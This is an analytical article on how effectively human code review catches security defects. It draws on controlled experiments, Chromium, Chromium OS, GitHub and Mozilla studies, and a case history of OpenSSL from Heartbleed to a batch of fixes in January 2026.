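The 3% estimate is imprecise because it comes from one success among 33 people. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to about 16%. At 16%, at least one of ten reviewers would succeed 83% of the time, instead of 26%. There is strong evidence that the instruction helps, but the number of extra reviewers needed to match its effect is uncertain.

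### Reviewers with the same blind spot

The formula assumes that reviewers' misses are independent. This is reasonable for strangers picked at random, but projects use reviewers from the same team, who have often learned from the same past accidents.

Suppose that half of all teams have met this kind of flaw before, and that each of their reviewers has a 40% chance of finding it. In the other half, each reviewer has a 2% chance. The average is still 21%, but the benefit of extra reviewers is much smaller:

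| Reviewers from one team | Formula with p = 21% | Teams that have met the flaw | Teams that haven't | Average of all teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 21% | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| **3** | 51% | 78% | 6% | 42% |
| **10** | 91% | 99% | 18% | 59% |

With ten reviewers, teams that know the flaw are almost certain to find it and gain little from an eleventh, while the other teams will probably miss it. The average across teams of (1 − p)^n, the chance that all n reviewers miss the flaw, is never smaller than the value calculated from the average p. Differences between teams can therefore lower the chance of finding the flaw below the formula's prediction, but cannot raise it above that.

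The 2021 results contain some evidence that misses aren't just bad luck. If they were, people who looked again should have succeeded at least as often as people looking for the first time, and probably more often, since they now knew there was something to find. Instead, only 13% found the negative quantity on the second look, compared with 21% on the first, and 46% found the SQL injection, compared with 65%. Fatigue or a hasty second reading may account for part of this drop, but the simplest explanation is that many of those who missed the flaw wouldn't have seen it however often they looked.

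The reviewers' reasons for missing flaws, such as never having learned about a flaw or leaving security to another team, are also ones that colleagues could easily share. The only person who found the logged password data without instructions worked at a bank that sends its staff warnings about sensitive information in logs. A second reviewer from that bank might well have found it too, while ten reviewers from a company that had never had such a problem might all have missed it. The participants worked alone, so these experiments can't measure the extent to which members of a real team miss the same flaws.

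Starting from an existing review can also give reviewers a blind spot. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of short programs with planted problems, mostly of code quality. Some started from nothing, and some from a review written by GPT-4, an AI model from 2023. Those who started from nothing commented on widely varying parts of the code, while those given a review mostly kept to the places it mentioned and found no more of the serious problems. The same happened when the researchers supplied a review that listed every planted problem and presented it as automatic. Ten people who begin with the same notes are likely to examine the same lines, so their chance of finding a flaw elsewhere will be lower than the formula gives.

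### How the experiments may mislead

As in the older inspection experiments, the code that Braz and her colleagues used was short and self-contained, with far more flaws per line than mature software should have. The catch rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in a large system. In Braz and Bacchelli's survey, some developers complained that a review shows only part of an application, while many security flaws depend on how its parts interact. The planted flaws also belonged to well-documented types.

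The choice of participants may also have raised the rates. They were volunteers recruited from web forums, social media and the researchers' own contacts, and their reward was a five-dollar donation to charity. In the 2022 experiment, 522 people opened the first page and 165 finished. The researchers then removed 15, including people who had left no comments. Those who remained were probably more conscientious than the average reviewer.

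Other features work in the opposite direction. Like Basili and Selby's participants, these reviewers were new to the code and would suffer no consequences if it failed. Braz and colleagues acknowledge that higher stakes make people more attentive, so developers who will have to maintain the code may find more of its everyday flaws. Many projects also run automated tools before the review. These tools can flag MD5 or a query assembled from text, so the project as a whole should catch such flaws more often than its reviewers do. The tools are much less likely to flag a negative number of vacation days, because recognizing that error depends on what the number represents.

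Prompting probably has a smaller effect in daily work than in the experiment, where participants received the instruction once, just before a single review. Developers who almost never find a vulnerability will probably stop noticing an instruction that appears above every change for two years.

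## What review caught and missed in Chromium and other large projects

Large open-source projects keep public records of their changes, review comments and security fixes, so researchers can study how review worked in software that millions of people use. The reviewers were doing their ordinary jobs, often in code they knew well, and could consult the rest of the program. But researchers didn't plant the defects, so they don't know how many there were in total.

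### Caught and missed defects in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) compared Chromium OS reviews that caught a security defect with reviews that missed one. Chromium OS is the open-source project behind the operating system on Google's Chromebook laptops. It has more than 41 million lines of code, and every change needs a reviewer's approval.

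To collect caught defects, the researchers searched the comments on 404,878 review requests from 2011 to 2019 for 105 words and phrases such as "overflow", "race" and "exploit", and found 7,572 comments. Two of them discarded those clearly unrelated to security and examined the other 1,337 together with the code. In 516 reviews, a defect met all three of their criteria for being caught: the reviewer had pointed to it, the code also looked vulnerable to the two researchers, and the code's author had admitted the mistake or made the suggested change.

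The missed defects came from the project's bug tracker, which listed 591 fixed security defects. For 239 of these, the researchers found a fix that had gone through the project's review system. They then used the project's records to find which change had last touched each line the fix altered, since that change had usually introduced the defect. When a fix only added code, such as a missing check, they traced the lines just before and after it. After correcting the results by hand, they had 374 changes that had contributed to the 239 defects, and a reviewer had approved each one.

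### Why these numbers don't give a catch rate

Review caught 516 of the 890 defects in the researchers' collection, or 58%. That share is close to the averages from the experiments, but it isn't a catch rate, because it depends on how hard the researchers looked for caught defects and for missed ones.

Doctors call this design a case-control study. A researcher who compares 500 people with a rare disease to 500 without it can learn what the patients have in common, but she can't estimate how widespread the disease is, because she chose the group sizes herself.

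Suppose the keyword search found a share a of all the defects that reviewers caught, and the bug tracker led to a share b of all those they missed. The catch rate would then be

(516 / a) / (516 / a + 374 / b)

If the study's sample includes 50% of the defects that review caught and 20% of those it missed, the catch rate is 36%. If it includes 20% of the caught defects and 50% of the missed ones, the rate is 78%. Nobody knows either share, and the share of missed defects is especially hard to estimate because some have not been discovered yet.

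The design can still compare kinds of defect. The collection contains 182 caught and 23 missed concurrency defects, in which parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other, so the odds of a catch are about 8 to 1. It also contains 9 caught and 72 missed defects in which the program failed to check input properly, which gives odds of 1 to 8. The odds of a catch are therefore about 63 times as high for concurrency defects. The unknown shares a and b cancel out of this ratio only if each is the same for both kinds of defect.

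### The kinds of defect that got through

These are some of the largest groups in the collection:

| Kind of defect | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| **Interference between parts running at the same time** | 182 | 23 |
| **Memory or another resource never released** | 71 | 4 |
| **Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory area** | 65 | 17 |
| **Call to a function known to be dangerous** | 53 | 0 |
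| **Access outside a memory area** | 42 | 16 |
| **Input not properly checked** | 9 | 72 |
| **Missing or faulty access control** | 8 | 58 |
| **Resource used after its release or expiry** | 3 | 62 |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch a defect when a few lines of code are enough to reveal it. For example, the C function `strcpy` copies text without checking whether it fits, and a reviewer can object as soon as they see its name. Reviewers tend to miss defects that only show up when the program runs, or that require understanding much more code. The photo-sharing service's missing ownership check would belong to the access-control group, in which reviewers caught 8 defects and missed 58.

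Use of a resource after its release is hard to see in one change. Suppose a developer at the photo-sharing service adds code that deletes a photo and releases its memory. If a caption editor in another file still holds the photo's address, it may later write to memory that now belongs to something else. The deletion code looks correct by itself, and a reviewer would have to know about the caption editor to see the problem. Basili and Selby's readers had similar trouble with defects that involved two parts of a program, even in short programs.

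Some of the contrast in the table probably comes from how the researchers collected the defects. Their search terms included "race", "deadlock", "leak" and "strcpy", but not "validate", "sanitize" or "free". The search would have overlooked a comment like "please check that this isn't negative". Paul and colleagues argue that overlooked comments don't affect their results, but this is true only if the search overlooked each kind of defect about equally often.

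The two collections also had different standards for inclusion. A caught defect only had to look vulnerable, while a missed one had to be serious enough for someone to report it as a security bug. This may help explain why no dangerous function calls appear among the missed defects. If reviewers missed a call to `strcpy` that later caused an overflow, the researchers could have classed the defect as access outside a memory area.

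An earlier study of Chromium, the browser on which Google Chrome is based, provides a partial check. In *A security perspective on code review*, Di Biase, Bruntink and Bacchelli (2016) collected 71 security problems that reviewers had caught and 114 that they had missed. They found the caught problems with a keyword search and traced the missed ones from a public list of known vulnerabilities. The paper's abstract swaps the two counts, but its text and tables both give them as they appear here.

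The browser results agree with those from Chromium OS on one important point. A group of C++ errors that includes using memory after its release made up 29% of the missed problems but only 11% of the caught ones. The studies disagree about out-of-bounds memory access, which made up 16% of the missed problems and 8% of the caught ones in the browser, but 4% and 8% in Chromium OS. Interference between parts running at the same time made up 35% of the caught defects in Chromium OS but only 6% in the browser. Together, the studies give fairly good evidence that reviewers often miss the use of released memory, but much weaker evidence that they are good at catching out-of-bounds access or interference.

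Di Biase and colleagues were surprised that reviewers missed so many C++ errors, because they considered these errors extremely localized and easy to check without reading much code beyond the change. Paul and colleagues attribute the same misses to the amount of code a reviewer has to understand. Their explanation better fits cases like the deleted photo, where one part of the program releases the memory and another part keeps using it.

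### What the successful reviews had in common

Paul and colleagues also tested which features of a review were associated with catching the defect. They measured 18 features, dropped those that largely duplicated others, and put the remaining 12 into a statistical model. Nine were significant.

Five of these raised the chance of a catch:

- The change was meant to fix a bug.
- The reviewer had done a larger share of the earlier reviews of that file.
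- The author and the reviewer had reviewed each other's code more often.
- The review took longer.
- The file was more complex.

The other four lowered it:

- The change touched more directories (folders of files).
- The reviewer had done more reviews in total.
- Developers had changed the file more often in the past.
- The file received more comments during the review.

The number of directories a change touched best distinguished the defects reviewers caught from those they missed. Each additional directory lowered the odds that reviewers would catch the defect by about a quarter. This supports the usual advice to keep each change small and limited to one purpose. It is better evidence than SmartBear's figures from Cisco because every change in this comparison contained a security defect.

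The odds of reviewers catching a defect were 4.55 times as high in bug fixes as in other changes. If reviewers had a 50% chance of catching a defect in an ordinary change, they would have an 82% chance of catching it in a bug fix. Paul and colleagues suggest that reviewers are more careful with bug fixes and that projects could mark other risky changes to get the same attention. This is plausible, because reviewers in experiments did much better when asked to look for security problems. Bug fixes may also be easier to read, because they usually have a single, stated purpose.

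The result on review time is harder to turn into advice. When a reviewer catches a defect, the author has to fix it and submit a new version, which lengthens the review. Some reviews were therefore long because the reviewer had caught something, so telling reviewers to take more time might help less than the figures suggest.

Reviewers who had done the most reviews were less likely to catch the defect. Paul and colleagues suggest that these reviewers may have been tired, had less time for each review, or learned little about security from ordinary reviewing. Projects may also send their hardest changes to their busiest reviewers. Reviewers who were more familiar with the file and the author were more likely to catch the defect.

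### Files with more reviewers had more vulnerabilities

A 2014 study by Meneely and colleagues found that vulnerable files in Chromium had gone through more reviews and had more reviewers than other files, even after the researchers allowed for file size. If Linus's law held for vulnerabilities, files that more people had reviewed should have had fewer of them. The study, which Thompson (2017) describes in *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security*, covered 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that came to light after release. The researchers labeled a file vulnerable if developers later had to fix a publicly listed vulnerability in it.

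One explanation, which Thompson mentions, is that people read less carefully when they know others are reading too. Psychologists call this the bystander effect. The developers in Braz and Bacchelli's interviews who left security to others similarly assumed that someone else would check it.

A simpler explanation is that risky files attract reviewers. Code that handles data from unknown websites is more likely to contain a vulnerability than code that draws a menu, and a sensible author will ask more people to look at it. An invented project of 1,000 files shows how strong this effect can be:

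| | Few reviewers | Many reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| **Risky files** | 6 of 20 vulnerable (30%) | 16 of 80 vulnerable (20%) |
| **Other files** | 16 of 800 vulnerable (2%) | 1 of 100 vulnerable (1%) |
| **All files** | 22 of 820 vulnerable (2.7%) | 17 of 180 vulnerable (9.4%) |

In this project, extra reviewers reduce the risk of a vulnerability by a third for risky files and by half for the others. Yet files with many reviewers are 3.5 times as likely to be vulnerable, because they include most of the risky files. Adjusting for file size wouldn't remove this association, since a risky file and a harmless one can be equally long.

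Frequent changes could produce the same pattern. Each change can introduce a vulnerability and may also bring in a new reviewer. Meneely found in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* that files changed by six or more developers were more likely to have a vulnerability after release. Attackers and security researchers may also search the most exposed files hardest, so more of those files' vulnerabilities become known.

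The Chromium OS study avoids part of this problem. All of its changes contained a defect, so risky files can't distort the comparison just by having more defects. The number of reviewers made no significant difference to whether they caught the defect. Thompson also found no significant relationship between the number of people who commented on a project's changes and the number of security bugs in its tracker. These results count against a large bystander effect, but they also don't support the idea that adding reviewers helps much.

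Di Biase and colleagues tentatively suggest that having more reviewers helps, because 39 of their 71 caught problems (55%) came up in reviews with more than two reviewers. They don't report how many reviews without a catch had more than two reviewers, so there is nothing to compare the 55% with. In three of the 39 cases, a reviewer had called in a security expert, who then found the problem. Some reviews may therefore have more people because a reviewer was already worried.

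Meneely and colleagues also found that files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had taken part in earlier reviews of vulnerability fixes. It is harder to attribute this result to risky files attracting reviewers. Those files should attract experienced security reviewers most of all, which would link experience with more vulnerable files rather than fewer. The finding is only a correlation, but together with the experiments on prompted review, it suggests that reviewers' knowledge matters more than their number.

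### Evidence that review helps

The vulnerabilities that review has stopped are the most direct evidence that it helps. In *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014), Bosu and colleagues identified 413 vulnerable changes among 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects, and concluded that review can find common types of vulnerability. That is about one per 650 requests, and the 516 catches in Chromium OS come to about one per 785. Both rates are probably too low, because a keyword search misses some catches. Even if the true rates were several times higher, reviewers would usually go through hundreds of changes between one vulnerability and the next.

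Security also takes up very little of the discussion. Di Biase and colleagues read 1,155 randomly chosen comments by Chromium reviewers and found that 11, or about 1%, raised a confirmed security problem. This doesn't measure the fraction of security problems that reviewers catch, but it fits the survey in which nine of 182 reviewers mentioned security without being prompted.

Thompson reports that McIntosh and colleagues studied Qt, VTK and ITK and found that defects after release were less common where reviewers had covered more of the changes and taken a larger part in discussing them. However, teams that review carefully may also test carefully, and the testing could account for some of the difference.

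Thompson looked for the same relationship in a much larger sample, revising a study he had published with David Wagner. He collected 2,881 projects from GitHub, with 464,280 reports of bugs and other issues. There were too many reports to read, so he trained a program to estimate how many in each project concerned security bugs. He counted a change as unreviewed if its author had merged it and nobody had commented on it.

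After controlling for a project's size, age, popularity and several other features, ten more unreviewed changes were associated with 3% more problem reports overall and 1.7% more security bug reports. One more comment on specific lines of code in the typical change was associated with 9% fewer problem reports overall, but no significant difference in security bug reports.

These effects are small, and the measurements are rough. Thompson's program was off by an average of 1.4 percentage points in tests where fewer than a fifth of the reports concerned security, and security bugs made up only about 4.5% of reports in the projects he studied. Such errors are more likely to hide a relationship than to create a false one. A quick approval by a second person also counted as a review, which could make real review look less useful than it is.

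To get closer to cause and effect, Thompson looked for projects that had suddenly started reviewing their changes. He found 102 that went from reviewing under 25% of changes to between 50% and 75%, and 42 that went from under 25% to at least 75%. He compared them with 1,576 projects that had continued to review few changes. The table shows how many security reports his model predicts for the later period:

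| Security reports in the earlier period | Still reviewing few changes | Now reviewing 50–75% | Now reviewing at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 6 | 12 | 7 |
| **10** | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| **50** | 34 | 21 | 27 |

Among projects with moderate review, those that already had many security reports seem to have benefited, while those with few ended up with more reports than the comparison projects. The group that reviewed the most showed no significant effect, but it had only 42 projects, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Thompson takes the results to suggest that review helps projects prone to security problems.

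This interpretation is plausible, but each project chose when to start reviewing. A project might start because it is gaining users, who then report more bugs. Thompson also suspects that some of the comparison projects were becoming less active, which would make review look worse than it is. His study gives some evidence that review reduces security problems, but no reliable estimate of how much.

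### Half of Mozilla's reviewed changes

*Investigating Code Review Quality* (Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, 2015) reports a seemingly much worse result. In a year of changes at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, 54% of the reviewed changes had introduced bugs.

The 54% is the share of changes that still had at least one known bug after review. It leaves out the bugs that reviewers caught, so it isn't the share of bugs they missed. A reviewer who catches nine of the ten defects in every change has a catch rate of 90%, but every change still goes in with a defect.

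The figure also depends on a rougher version of the tracing method used for Chromium OS. Kononenko and colleagues took every change with a number from Mozilla's bug tracker, looked at the lines it removed or replaced, and blamed the earlier changes that had last touched those lines. They checked 429 of these links between changes by hand and rejected 39 (9%), all of which involved only formatting, comments or blank lines.

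A larger problem is that Mozilla also gives bug numbers to work that doesn't fix a bug. The largest change in the data, labeled "Bug 724531", added a library of more than a million lines. The researchers excluded it because of its size, but smaller changes that fix nothing could remain. If a developer rewrites a line to add a feature under a bug number, the method may attribute a nonexistent bug to the original line's author.

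The method also misses bugs. It ignores lines that a fix adds, so if a fix only adds a missing check, the method can't trace the bug to an earlier change. It also can't count bugs that nobody reported within the study period, which ended six months after the last change studied. The true share of faulty changes could therefore be higher or lower than 54%. The study still shows that many bugs get past review at a project with strict rules, where at least one reviewer has to approve each change.

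### What a better test would need

Thompson describes an experiment that would settle more of these questions. Researchers would recruit projects that don't use review, randomly assign half to start reviewing every change, and compare the two groups' quality and security. He considers this difficult and possibly too expensive. Randomizing within one project, as at Lucent, would be easier, but vulnerabilities are so rare that the experiment would have to be enormous.

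Suppose a project catches one vulnerability in every 650 changes, and adding a reviewer would raise that rate by 30%. Researchers would need about 130,000 changes with the additional reviewer and another 130,000 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. At the average pace of the Chromium OS records, collecting that many changes would take about five years.

Such an experiment could show whether an extra reviewer catches more vulnerabilities, but it wouldn't give a catch rate, because some missed ones could stay undiscovered for years, as Heartbleed did.

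## OpenSSL: Heartbleed and the flaws found after it

OpenSSL is a library (code that other programs use) for encrypting data and checking where it came from. It is best known for implementing TLS, the protocol that protects connections to web addresses beginning with "https". So many websites and devices rely on OpenSSL that one defect can expose passwords at thousands of organizations. Heartbleed, which became public on 7 April 2014, was such a defect. Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, cites an estimate that it left between 24% and 55% of popular websites using TLS open to attack.

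### How a heartbeat message leaked memory

Setting up an encrypted connection takes work, so two computers may want to keep one open even when they have nothing to send. A heartbeat message lets one of them check that the other is still there. The sender transmits some data, known as the payload, and the receiver sends the same data back. A request has four parts:

- one byte that marks it as a request
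- two bytes that state the length of the payload
- the payload
- at least 16 bytes of padding, which the receiver ignores

The faulty versions of OpenSSL set aside enough memory for a reply of the stated length. They then copied that many bytes into the reply, starting at the first byte of the payload, and sent it. They never compared the stated length with the number of bytes that had arrived.

Suppose an attacker sends the single letter "A" as the payload but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. The whole message is 20 bytes long (1 + 2 + 1 + 16). OpenSSL copies 65,535 bytes starting at the "A". The first is the letter, the next 16 are the padding, and the other 65,518 are whatever lies next in the server's memory. They might include another user's password or the website's private key, the secret number it uses to prove its identity. The attacker can't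 choose what comes back but can repeat the request many times. Within days of the announcement, researchers extracted private keys from a test server that the internet company Cloudflare set up as a challenge.

Heartbleed is a memory-safety error, like the overlong caption at the photo-sharing service, but it reads past the end of a buffer instead of writing past it. Such a read usually damages nothing, so the server keeps running and its owner notices no problem.

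The repair took only a few lines, of which this is the most important:

`if (1 + 2 + payload + 16 > s->s3->rrec.length) return 0;`

`payload` holds the stated length, despite its name, and the right side of the `>` is the number of bytes that arrived. For the attacker's message, the left side is 65,554 and the right side is 20, so OpenSSL discards the request. If the sender had stated the true length, 1, both sides would be 20 and OpenSSL would reply.

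### From New Year's Eve 2011 to April 2014

Robin Seggelmann, then a doctoral student in Münster, Germany, wrote the heartbeat code for OpenSSL. He also co-wrote the standard that defines heartbeat messages. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's four core developers, reviewed the change and added it to the shared code on 31 December 2011. Version 1.0.1, released on 14 March 2012, included the code and had heartbeats on by default.

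Two groups found the defect independently. *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed* (Wheeler, 2014) reports that Neel Mehta and his team at Google discovered it on 21 March 2014 while reviewing the source code. Engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it in early April with a fuzzer. OpenSSL released the fix on 7 April, a little over two years after version 1.0.1 came out.

Seggelmann told the Sydney Morning Herald, "I missed validating a variable containing a length," The Daily Dot reported. He had submitted the code just before midnight on New Year's Eve, but he said the timing had nothing to do with the mistake, according to Linux Today's *Heartbleed coder admits oversight but backs open source*. He also said the reviewer had failed to notice the missing check. The Register (2014) suggested that Seggelmann and Henson might have been the only people who studied the code before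 other developers adopted it.

These accounts of the review come from Seggelmann, not Henson. They don't show how long Henson spent on the change or what he looked for, so it is unclear whether he read the faulty lines carefully or skimmed them. One miss also shows little about a reviewer's skill, since about a third of reviewers in the 2021 experiment by Braz and colleagues missed even the textbook SQL injection.

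### Why the defect stayed hidden

OpenSSL had very few people to look for defects, despite having nearly 1,500 open issues. Walden reports that it had no full-time developers and received about $2,000 a year in donations. Wheeler, however, says that one person worked on it full time and that most of its money came from contracts for specific work. The Register counted 429,699 lines of code. At Fagan's rates, a team of four would need about 25,000 person-hours to inspect that much code, equivalent to roughly 14 years of work for one person.

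The code was also hard to read. Walden found that OpenSSL had no style guide, that different parts followed different conventions, and that some files had conditions and loops nested 13 levels deep. In the heartbeat code, a reader might reasonably expect the variable `payload` to hold the data, but it held the data's length.

No line in the change that introduced Heartbleed looked wrong. Copying a given number of bytes is routine in C, and the mistake was a missing check before the copy. Reviewers of Chromium OS also missed most of the defects that came from unchecked input. Heartbleed may have been easier to spot than some of those, because finding it did not require knowledge of distant parts of the program.

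Anyone checking the code also had a written rule to compare it with, as Basili and Selby's readers did. The heartbeat standard, which Seggelmann had helped write, requires a receiver to discard a message whose stated length is too large. Even though he knew the rule, he evidently didn't notice that his own code broke it.

Automated tools would mostly have missed the defect too. Wheeler concludes that the static analysis tools Coverity and CodeSonar would not have found it, nor would Klocwork in its normal configuration. The code passed data through so many layers that the tools could not trace the length received from the network to the memory copy that used it. Wheeler knows of one tool, the free program CQual++, that could have found Heartbleed without special settings. His evidence is a message from someone at an unnamed government laboratory, who also called the program somewhat difficult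 to run.

Ordinary tests check that a program responds correctly to valid input, and OpenSSL responded correctly to valid heartbeat requests. Measuring how much of the code the tests execute can't reveal a missing check. Fuzzers send invalid input to make a program crash, but reading past the end of a buffer seldom causes a crash.

### What would have caught it

Wheeler lists twelve methods that he thinks would have caught Heartbleed, or probably would have. These seven show how different they are:

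| Method | How it would expose Heartbleed |
|---|---|
| **Tests with invalid input** | A test states a false length and expects no reply |
| **Fuzzing with a memory checker** | The program stops as soon as it reads outside the memory it should use |
| **Review of every input field** | The reviewer must show where the code checks each value that comes from outside |
| **Fuzzing with a check on replies** | The reply is far longer than the request |
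| **Shared tests for several TLS libraries** | A test written for another library's length check fails on OpenSSL |
| **A safer programming language** | The language prevents reads outside the allotted memory |
| **An independent security audit** | The auditor assumes that the code is vulnerable until shown otherwise |

Two of the twelve succeeded in practice. Mehta's team found Heartbleed by auditing the code, and Codenomicon found it by checking the server's replies. Codenomicon's fuzzer first measured the size of the reply to each kind of valid request, then looked for unusually large replies. In the example above, sending 20 bytes returns 65,554, more than 3,000 times as many. The fuzzer then searched the reply for signs of material from the server's memory.

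The case for the other methods relies partly on hindsight. Wheeler expects that a checklist would have worked if it had required reviewers to show that the code validated every field from an untrusted source. In the experiments by Hatton and by Braz and colleagues, checklists made no significant difference. Wheeler's rule is stricter than the questions Braz and colleagues used, because a reviewer would have to point to the line that performs each check. It might therefore be more effective, but he reports no trial of it.

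Wheeler distinguishes reviewing a change from auditing a program. A reviewer has to judge whether a new feature works while also looking for vulnerabilities, whereas an auditor can concentrate on security. He cites an experiment by Kupsch and Miller in which a human audit of one program found 15 serious vulnerabilities. One commercial analysis tool found six of these, and another found one. The experiment gives no catch rate, but the careful human auditors did much better than the tools of 2009.

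Mehta's discovery supports the same distinction. Another reviewer had already approved the code he was reading, but he was looking for security problems, as the prompted reviewers in the experiments were.

Wheeler also uses the discovery to defend open-source software. Google's staff hadn't written OpenSSL, but they could audit it because its code was public. That is how the "eyeballs" in Raymond's essay should work, although the discovery took two years. Wheeler attributes the delay to people starting with similar assumptions, which would have given them the same blind spots.

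### Finding Heartbleed again by fuzzing

In *How Heartbleed could've been found*, Boeck (2015) tested one of these methods on the last vulnerable version of OpenSSL. He combined the fuzzer american fuzzy lop (afl) with Address Sanitizer. Afl tracks the path each input takes through a program, and when an input reaches code that earlier inputs didn't, afl modifies it to generate new ones. Address Sanitizer is a compiler option that stops a program when it accesses memory outside the areas set aside for it.

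At the time, afl could feed a program files but not network messages. Boeck therefore wrote a small program in which two copies of OpenSSL connected to each other, and he saved their messages as files. He gave afl the first message to alter. About six hours later, Address Sanitizer stopped the program when the heartbeat code tried to read 32,768 bytes, past the end of a 17,736-byte area of memory.

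Wheeler had thought a fuzzer that alters existing messages would probably need to start from a heartbeat message. Boeck gave afl only the opening message of an ordinary connection, and afl produced a heartbeat by changing it. This makes Boeck's result stronger than Wheeler's analysis suggests, because someone who had never heard of heartbeats could have used the same setup.

Boeck knew the defect existed and chose to fuzz the part of OpenSSL that contained it, although he tried not to use what he knew. He doubts that anyone could have done this easily before April 2014. Few people had heard of afl then, and he had failed to make an earlier version work with Address Sanitizer. His experiment is good evidence that fuzzing could find Heartbleed, but weaker evidence that OpenSSL's developers were careless not to have fuzzed the code in 2012.

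In a mailing-list discussion of the result, afl's creator, Zalewski (2015), asked why nobody had done this earlier. Vendors of commercial tools had told him they had no time for open-source projects, but he doubted this because they would have wanted the credit for such a find. Arnold (2015), in *Hanno Boeck found Heartbleed using afl + ASan!*, replied that storing messages as files was clever but would not scale far beyond the opening messages of a few protocols, because each new use would require someone to understand the protocol and write another small program.

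### New money, new rules and two audits

After Heartbleed, the Linux Foundation started the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support open-source projects that the internet depends on. The initiative paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a code audit, and donations paid for two more developers. Walden reports that by December 2014 the team had grown from two main developers to fifteen members.

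Others decided to replace OpenSSL rather than repair it. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system known for security, copied its code to start their own version, LibreSSL. They simplified the code and removed support for obsolete computers. Google started another version, BoringSSL, for Android and its Chrome browser.

In June 2014, OpenSSL published a list of its problems, including a lack of code review. From July, a core team member had to review and approve every submission. In 2017 the project raised the requirement to two approved developers, at least one from its management committee. The developers also deleted old code, adopted a single style, wrote more tests and added fuzzing.

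Walden counted the vulnerabilities that people reported before, during and after this work:

| Period | Vulnerabilities | Per year | Average severity, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before 2014** | 64 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| **2014–2016** | 91 | 30.3 | 5.3 |
| **2017–2019** | 22 | 7.3 | 4.2 |

Only five of the 91 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2016 were in code written after Heartbleed. The other 86 were in older code, so the count before 2014 was low largely because people had looked so little. The small number in newer code doesn't show that it was much cleaner, because there was less of it and people had had less time to find its defects.

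It is also unclear how much of this improvement came from review. Sixteen of the vulnerability reports list fuzzing as the technique that found the flaw. The others list no technique, so human readers may have found many of those flaws.

The two audits combined reading the code with fuzzing. The first, in 2016, covered version 1.1.0 and reported two flaws that might let an attacker run code and two that might let an attacker crash or block a service. Only one entry in OpenSSL's list of vulnerabilities credits that audit team. The second audit, published in 2019, focused on version 1.1.1's code for the new version of the TLS protocol and its random number generator. It found two flaws that could have let an attacker crash or block a service, and the developers fixed both before the release.

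### Twelve more vulnerabilities in January 2026

On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL released fixes for another twelve vulnerabilities. In *OpenSSL Security Advisory*, Mraz (2026) rates one as High, one as Moderate and ten as Low. He credits researchers at AISLE, a vendor of AI security tools, with reporting all twelve, and notes that someone else had reported one independently. AISLE's staff also wrote or helped write five of the fixes.

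AISLE (2026) attributes the findings to "AI-driven discovery". The company has a commercial interest in that description. OpenSSL independently confirmed in its advisory that the flaws were real, but the advisory doesn't cover how AISLE found them, how much its staff contributed or how many false alarms they had to discard.

The flaw rated High is in code that reads an encrypted message format used by some email programs. Each message includes a value needed for decryption. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size buffer without checking that it would fit, so an attacker could send a longer value and overwrite the memory beyond the buffer. This could crash the program or possibly let the attacker run code. The attacker needed no key because OpenSSL copied the value before checking that the message was genuine.

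The Moderate flaw is in code that reads private-key files. OpenSSL took the length of a key from the file and wrote that many bytes into a 64-byte buffer. Mraz rates this flaw lower because programs seldom accept such files from untrusted sources. In both cases, as with Heartbleed, OpenSSL used a length from outside without checking it. The new flaws are potentially worse because they make the program write past the end of a buffer, whereas Heartbleed made it read past the end.

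A fuzzer that detects only crashes would miss at least two of the flaws rated Low, because they neither crash the program nor access the wrong memory. In one, OpenSSL's command-line tool signed only the first 16 megabytes of a larger file and reported success, so someone could alter the rest without detection. In the other, certain calls left up to 15 bytes at the end of a message unencrypted.

The advisory also gives a minimum age for each flaw, because Mraz states which supported versions contain it:

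| Oldest version known to be affected | Released | Flaws | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.0.2** | 2015 | 3 | Low |
| **1.1.1** | 2018 | 4 | Low |
| **3.0** | 2021 | 1 | High |
| **3.3** | 2024 | 2 | Low |
| **3.4** | 2024 | 1 | Moderate |
| **3.5** | 2025 | 1 | Low |

The three oldest flaws had therefore been in released code for at least eleven years. They may be much older, since OpenSSL didn't check versions before 1.0.2. Particle News' *OpenSSL Patches 12 Flaws Found by AISLE in Coordinated January Update* (2026) dates some of the flaws to 1998, the year of OpenSSL's first release. That is possible, but Particle News is a news aggregator, and OpenSSL's advisory doesn't give that date.

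OpenSSL's account of the High-severity flaw was still incomplete after the fix. On 10 February, Jan Lübbe of Pengutronix reported that the flaw also affected a second, related kind of message, and OpenSSL (2026) updated its advisory.

### Neglect or the limits of review

OpenSSL's history can be read as an example of what happens when nobody pays for the upkeep of important software. The strongest evidence for this reading is that reported vulnerabilities rose from 4 a year to 30 after the project received money and attention. Nearly all of those flaws were already in the code, and people found them when they looked. The later fall in average severity suggests that the work made OpenSSL safer.

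The other reading is that review misses flaws like these even when a project has resources. Heartbleed had passed a review by one of the people who knew OpenSSL best. The ages of the 2026 flaws are stronger evidence. Five of them, including those rated High and Moderate, affect version 3.0 or later but not version 1.1.1 from September 2018, so the faulty code must have gone in after OpenSSL began to require two reviewers. The High flaw came from the same kind of mistake as Heartbleed and was in released versions for more than four years, about twice as long.

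Defenders of the first reading can say that even the larger team was small for the amount of code. Many of the twelve flaws were in little-used features, which reviewers and auditors may have had good reason to leave until last. The 2019 audit, for example, didn't concentrate on the parts of version 1.1.1 where AISLE later found flaws, so it is poor evidence that careful auditors overlooked them. But heartbeats were a little-used feature too, and attackers can target whichever part of a program has had the least attention.

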